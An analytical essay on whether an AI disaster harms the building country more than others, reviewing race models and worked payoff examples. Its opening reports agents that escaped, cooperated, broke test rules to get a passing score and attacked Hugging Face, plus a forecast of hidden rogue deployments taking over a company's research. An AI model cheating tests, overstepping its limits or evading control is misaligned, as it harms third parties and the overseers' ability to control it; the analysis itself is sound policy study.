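Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one before a disaster. She had expected a few escaped agents looking for an answer key, but she found a large group working together on projects that outlasted individual agents. Some agents accepted losses for the sake of the others. Compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

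Cotra expects agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months of her August essay. More capable models could then join it, weaken the company's security and gradually take control of its research. Governments and armed forces would be in danger later, once they depended on the company's systems. In this forecast the developer is the first target, consistent with step 3, but the agents also need the developer to host them. The harm to its country comes last.

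"More than halfway" is an impression that can't be checked against any scale. The attack supports Cotra's claims about scale and cooperation. It supports the later stages of the forecast less well, because these agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they easily could have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of the scorer.

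Techdirt objects to the word "rogue", arguing that it unhelpfully attributes human qualities to software and distracts from more important issues. A guest on PBS's *Amanpour and Company* made the argument more fully, saying that companies deliberately built models that could carry out cyberattacks, gave them ambiguous goals and the necessary tools, failed to monitor them, and then acted surprised. The guest said the models were "just pursuing an objective they have been trained to do by OpenAI".

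This reading fits Anthropic's incidents fairly well, since the models had instructions to attack and the company had connected them to the internet by mistake. It fits the Hugging Face incident less well. The ExploitGym instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents discussed that rule at length while trying to get around it. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they knew that doing so was outside their task. OpenAI had trained them to want a passing score, and they pursued it by means the company had prohibited.

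Techdirt's objection to the word "rogue" is useful for the home-state argument even if Cotra is right about the danger. The word suggests a rebellion against the makers, so readers will expect the makers to be the main victims. The agents at Hugging Face, however, broke their makers' rules to do well on a test the makers had set.

### Costs that came afterward

The developers have also suffered from governments' reactions. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Albanese promised unspecified legal consequences for the Australian breach. US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman in September about the agents' use of public websites and reports that OpenAI had restricted independent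 auditing. METR, by contrast, called OpenAI "very forthcoming" with METR's investigators.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. The Commission may have trouble applying the AI Act because some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

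The developers bear these costs because courts and regulators hold them responsible, and would do so wherever the agents had caused harm. Whether the home state also loses money depends on who collects it. If California wins damages, a Californian company will pay the state of California, and the money will stay in the United States. A European or Australian fine would take money out of the country for harm that the agents had mostly done to somebody else.

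## What policy arguments and race models assume about who is harmed

If a government races a rival to build powerful AI, an accident in either country's project could harm it. Staying out of the race is safer if an accident would mostly hurt the country that caused it, but offers no protection if an accident in either project would hurt the government equally. Writers on AI races often assume one or the other without much argument, and their advice can depend on which they assume.

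### The case against racing

The Center for AI Policy comes closest to placing the harm on the builder. Besides its examples of hacking and plagues, it describes a misaligned AI that is told to build power plants and takes most of the electricity to keep itself running longer. It concludes that it would not matter if China got such an AI first, because the technology is "a curse that makes the people who invent it less powerful". This is a stronger claim than its comparison with an exploding missile, which is as likely to hurt its builders as their opponents.

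The essay relies mainly on an analogy. Training by human approval works while an AI is less perceptive than its trainers, but a more capable one may behave like a teenager who tells the parents what they want to hear and then sneaks out of the house. The analogy gives a reason to expect deception but little indication of where the harm would fall, since a teenager who has sneaked out can cause trouble anywhere.

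Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority "jeopardizes the security of all states". They use this to explain why states might sabotage one another's most dangerous projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

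Fear of a rival's accident can justify sabotage only if the damage would cross borders. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a second motive for sabotage, since a rival that kept control of a highly capable AI would threaten other states' survival. Their strategy could therefore still make sense if accidents mostly hurt the builder, though the case for intervening would be weaker.

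People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this assumption is also a reason not to race, because a system able to overwhelm the great powers' armed forces would, by definition, threaten the existence of the state that built it if it escaped control. They add that an AI could gain such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, before rivals caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

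This is a good reason for a state to fear its own project, but a system that could defeat every army would threaten every country, so the argument doesn't show that the builder would suffer more than anyone else. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that such a system would endanger all humanity.

They also show how a state could accept the danger and race anyway. Suppose the United States believes its own project has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophic loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build the system itself.

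Unequal harm would not easily change that decision. Suppose the 20% is split evenly between the chance of a Chinese accident and the chance of domination, and each outcome at its worst counts as a harm of 100. If the United States builds, its expected harm is 10. If it holds back, its expected harm is 20 if a Chinese accident would hurt it as much as its own, 14 if it would hurt 40% as much, and 10 if it would do no harm at all. Even in the last case, holding back is no better than building, because domination is as bad as before.

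### Models with equal harm

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple race model that many later ones extend. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that this assumes a disaster affects all competitors equally.

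Suppose there are two teams, the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing safety just under s − 0.3. Overtaking is then worth roughly s − 0.3 to that team, and staying behind is worth 0.4s, so it does better by overtaking when s is above 0.5. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay ahead is therefore 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

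The chance of disaster depends heavily on the assumption that both teams are harmed equally. If a disaster still leaves the builder with 0 but leaves the other team with 0.2, the expected payoff from staying behind becomes 0.4s + 0.2(1 − s), and overtaking is attractive only when s is above 0.625. The leader can be more careful because its rival has less to gain by cutting safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 37.5%.

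Later models of races between states mostly assume that the harm is shared. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies a military technology whose failure could affect all states, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe) also assumes shared risks. It finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. A state that expected to bear most of the harm itself would have another reason to wait.

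Equal harm is a modeling choice in all of these works, not a finding about AI. It suits a disaster that kills everyone much better than a failure that blacks out one country's power grid.

### A model in which only the reckless suffer

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume the opposite. Competitors in their model either follow safety precautions, which are slow and costly, or ignore them. Those who ignore them risk a setback that wipes out all their gains, while a careful rival loses nothing. Over time, competitors copy whichever strategy does best.

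Competitors are not reliably careful even when each bears all the harm from its own accidents. Suppose that in a short race with a large prize, ignoring safety makes a competitor 1.5 times as fast. The competitors as a group do better by being careful if the chance of a setback is above 33%, but they settle on careful behavior only if it is above 78%. Between those figures, they cut corners and are worse off for it.

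In a supplement, Han and colleagues model disasters that also destroy part of a careful rival's gains. This makes little difference in short races, because a careful competitor facing a reckless one would probably lose the main prize anyway and so has few gains to destroy. That may be true of a company, but a country that loses an AI race still has cities, an economy and a population that a disaster could destroy.

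In long races, shared harm makes recklessness more common. With the figures Han and colleagues use and no outside monitoring, if setbacks hurt only the reckless, a strategy of being careful until the rival cuts corners prevails over recklessness once the chance of a setback is above 25%. That threshold rises to 33% if a careful rival also loses half its gains, and to 50% if it loses all of them, because being careful then gives it less protection. Han and colleagues count the extra risk-taking as an improvement, because at these levels of risk the competitors save more by skipping safety precautions than they lose in setbacks, but they don't count harm to anyone outside the race.

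They also state that the threat is "greater for the creator", which is close to the home-state claim. They support this by citing two earlier works. One of these, by Armstrong and colleagues, uses a model in which the creator and its rivals receive the same payoff in a disaster.

### Why a shared disaster may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest conclusion about equal harm. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes nearly everything. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is aligned and D the cost of a disaster to each state. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

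- State that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- State that waits: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. A state prefers to deploy before its rival whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

With a 90% chance of alignment, a deployment cost of 10 and a disaster cost of 1,000, a state will deploy once the prize is worth about 11. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 122. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because states in it rationally deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had deployed one. Doubling the disaster cost to 2,000 would raise the upper figure to 233 and leave the lower one at 11, so a worse disaster widens the region without making states less willing to deploy.

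Tan assumes that the disaster harms both states equally and leaves unequal harm to future research, but the formula is easy to adapt. If the state that waits suffers only 40% of the harm, 60% of the harm no longer cancels out, and a state will deploy only once the prize is worth about 78. That is still too early for the two states together, because counting both their losses raises the threshold to 167. The two thresholds are equal only when the builder bears all the harm.

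Tan's own remedy would have a similar effect. A regulator would make a developer hand over a large sum before deployment and would keep it if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that, to produce the best outcome, this private liability would have to be twice the harm the disaster would do to one state. No company or government could put up that much against a global catastrophe, but Tan argues that a smaller sum would still encourage delay. In the adapted example, the builder suffers 600 in harm that the bystander escapes, and this affects the decision exactly as a liability of 600 would.

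Many people hope that a limited AI disaster would serve as a warning shot and persuade states to slow down. Tan doubts it. If a misaligned AI would harm every state equally, whichever one built it, then raising each state's estimate of that harm would not change its choice between racing and waiting. A disaster that showed builders suffering far more than bystanders would give every builder a new reason to wait. The incidents of 2026 did not clearly show this, since they had victims both inside and outside the United States.

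### When a pause pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that a loss of control would harm the developer and its rival alike, but they find that self-interest can lead states to pause. In their model, a state that pauses takes every precaution and might still win, in which case no disaster happens, so pausing reduces the chance that anyone causes a catastrophe. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state that waits leaves the decision to its rival.

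A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1, and derive the cost at which each state would pause. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they consider, their formulas give these results:

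| Cost of catastrophe | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because a state that races is then less likely to win. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

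If the bystander suffers only 40% of the harm, the upper threshold, above which a state will pause even if its rival races, falls from 8.9 to about 4.3 in the winner-take-all case. The lower threshold stays at 1.6 because it applies when the rival has already paused and so can't cause an accident in this model. Unequal harm therefore doesn't lead states that both prefer racing to pause, but it greatly narrows the range in which a pause depends on trust.

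### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how the division of harm affects a decision to race. Suppose winning the race rather than losing it is worth 50 to each state, the chance of disaster is 0.1 whoever builds the AI, and the builder loses 1,000 in a disaster. A state that builds the AI then has an expected loss from disaster of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If it lets its rival build instead, its loss depends on how much of the harm reaches a bystander.

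| Bystander's harm, as a share of the builder's | Expected loss if the state builds | Expected loss if the rival builds | Does racing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 100 | 150 | Yes |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | Breaks even |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | No |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | No |

When harm is equal, the state expects to lose 100 whoever builds the AI, so it may as well compete for the 50 that winning is worth. When a bystander suffers 40% as much as the builder, building the AI adds 60 to the state's expected loss compared with letting the rival build it, which is more than the 50 it would gain by winning. The state breaks even when a bystander suffers 50% as much as the builder. The first row covers disasters that do more damage abroad, for instance in countries that have handed critical systems to an imported AI. A state that expected to suffer more as a bystander than as the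 builder would have an extra reason to race, because building the AI itself would reduce its expected loss by 50.

So far the example assumes that somebody will build the AI. Suppose instead that both states could hold back, that this would be worth 25 to each, and that each would have an even chance of winning if both raced. With losing safely counted as 0, one state's expected payoffs are:

| Outcome | Equal harm | Bystander suffers 40% |
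|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 25 | 25 |
| Only this state builds | −50 | −50 |
| Only the rival builds | −100 | −40 |
| Both race | −75 | −45 |

If a misaligned AI would harm both states equally, a state does best to hold back when its rival holds back (a payoff of 25 rather than −50) and to race when its rival races (−75 rather than −100). Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their own example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and only 1 if both race, but a state that doubts its rival's restraint will race. They therefore recommend an agreement with inspections, so that each side can confirm the other is complying.

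If the bystander suffers only 40%, holding back is better whatever the rival does, since −40 is better than −45. Each state can then hold back without trusting the other.

The equal-harm column also shows why Tan and other researchers disagree about whether a worse disaster would deter states. Tan compares only the last two rows, where the rival is going ahead regardless. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins. In that model, a bad enough disaster can make mutual restraint stable, as it can in the first two rows.

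### Less reason to help a rival

Unequal harm also has a drawback, because it gives the bystander less reason to help prevent a rival's accident. In the worked example, the bystander's expected loss from the rival's project falls from 100 to 40. Suppose the bystander has discovered a safety technique that would cut the rival's chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.05, but sharing it would add 30 to the bystander's expected loss because the rival could also use the technique to make a more powerful AI. Under equal harm, the lower chance of disaster reduces the bystander's expected loss by 50, so it shares the technique. If it suffers only 40% of the harm, the reduction is 20, so it keeps the technique to itself.

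The rival would still gain 50 from the technique and could offer something in return. Any payment between 10 and 50 would leave both states better off. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a similar exchange, in which the leading state shares technical discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Their model assumes that the benefits of a technology go to its owner while the risks are widely distributed. If the owner also bore the risks, the leader would gain less safety from the agreement, so protecting its lead would have to be a larger part of its reason to agree.

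The same change weakens the case for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues make. Under equal harm, the bystander in the example fears the rival's accident (an expected loss of 100) more than losing the race (50), but at a 40% share it fears losing the race more. It might still attack the rival's data centers, but mainly to stop the rival from succeeding, so a promise of better safety precautions would reassure it less.

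If the harm would fall mainly on the state that built the AI, each state therefore has more reason to be careful with its own project and less reason to care about the safety of other states' projects. People who urge governments to slow down sometimes warn both that a state's own AI would turn on it and that a loss of control anywhere threatens everyone equally. Each warning weakens the other, because the more the harm is concentrated on the builder, the less equally other states share it. The first is better suited to persuading a government to be careful on its own, and the second to persuading it to sign a treaty.

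### What the calculation takes for granted

Unequal harm makes a government cautious only if its leaders believe the harm would be unequal. If a bystander would suffer 40% as much as the builder but leaders think the figure is 80%, they see only 20 in extra harm from building and will race for the gain of 50. Roussel and colleagues similarly argue that states act on how much harm they think a loss of control would do. They argue that this perceived harm has been rising, and cite open letters from researchers, the creation of government safety institutes, and a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This evidence doesn't show which country people expect a disaster to hit.

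In 2023, China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which, as Roussel and colleagues note, raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. China's signature shows official concern, but not whether Chinese leaders expect an accident to hurt the builder most. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking a race that "all humanity could lose". If they are right, the first table is a poor guide for Washington because it assumes that the rival will build, and the second is more useful.

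Leaders also have to think a disaster is reasonably likely. With a bystander share of 40%, racing is worthwhile unless the chance of disaster is above about 8%. If that chance is below 5%, racing is worthwhile even if the builder would bear all the harm.

The example also gives both projects the same chance of disaster. Tan points out that developers tend to think they are safer than their rivals, which gives them an extra reason to build first. Suppose a state puts its own chance of disaster at 0.1 and its rival's at 0.2, and a bystander suffers 40% as much harm as the builder. The state then expects to lose 100 by building and 80 by letting the rival build. Its confidence in its own engineers has canceled most of the effect of unequal harm, leaving a difference of only 20, so it races.

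The value of winning matters just as much. It is 50 in the example, but a government that feared permanent domination by its rival might put it at 500. That government would build however the harm was divided, because building can add at most 100 to the harm it suffers.

Finally, the example treats each state as one decision-maker that bears all of its country's losses. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may put its short-term interests ahead of the nation's. A company may likewise race because it would gain much of the benefit while the country's other citizens bore most of the damage. Harm concentrated in the home state restrains such a company only if the government makes it pay for that harm. Leaders may respond more to a threat to their own power, and Musk appealed to that concern when he warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence could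 unseat them.

The argument also depends on how severe the disaster is. If it killed everyone, the bystander's share would be 100%, and the builder would have no more to fear from its own project than from its rival's. Unequal harm can restrain a state only from risking disasters that would hurt it more than they hurt other countries.
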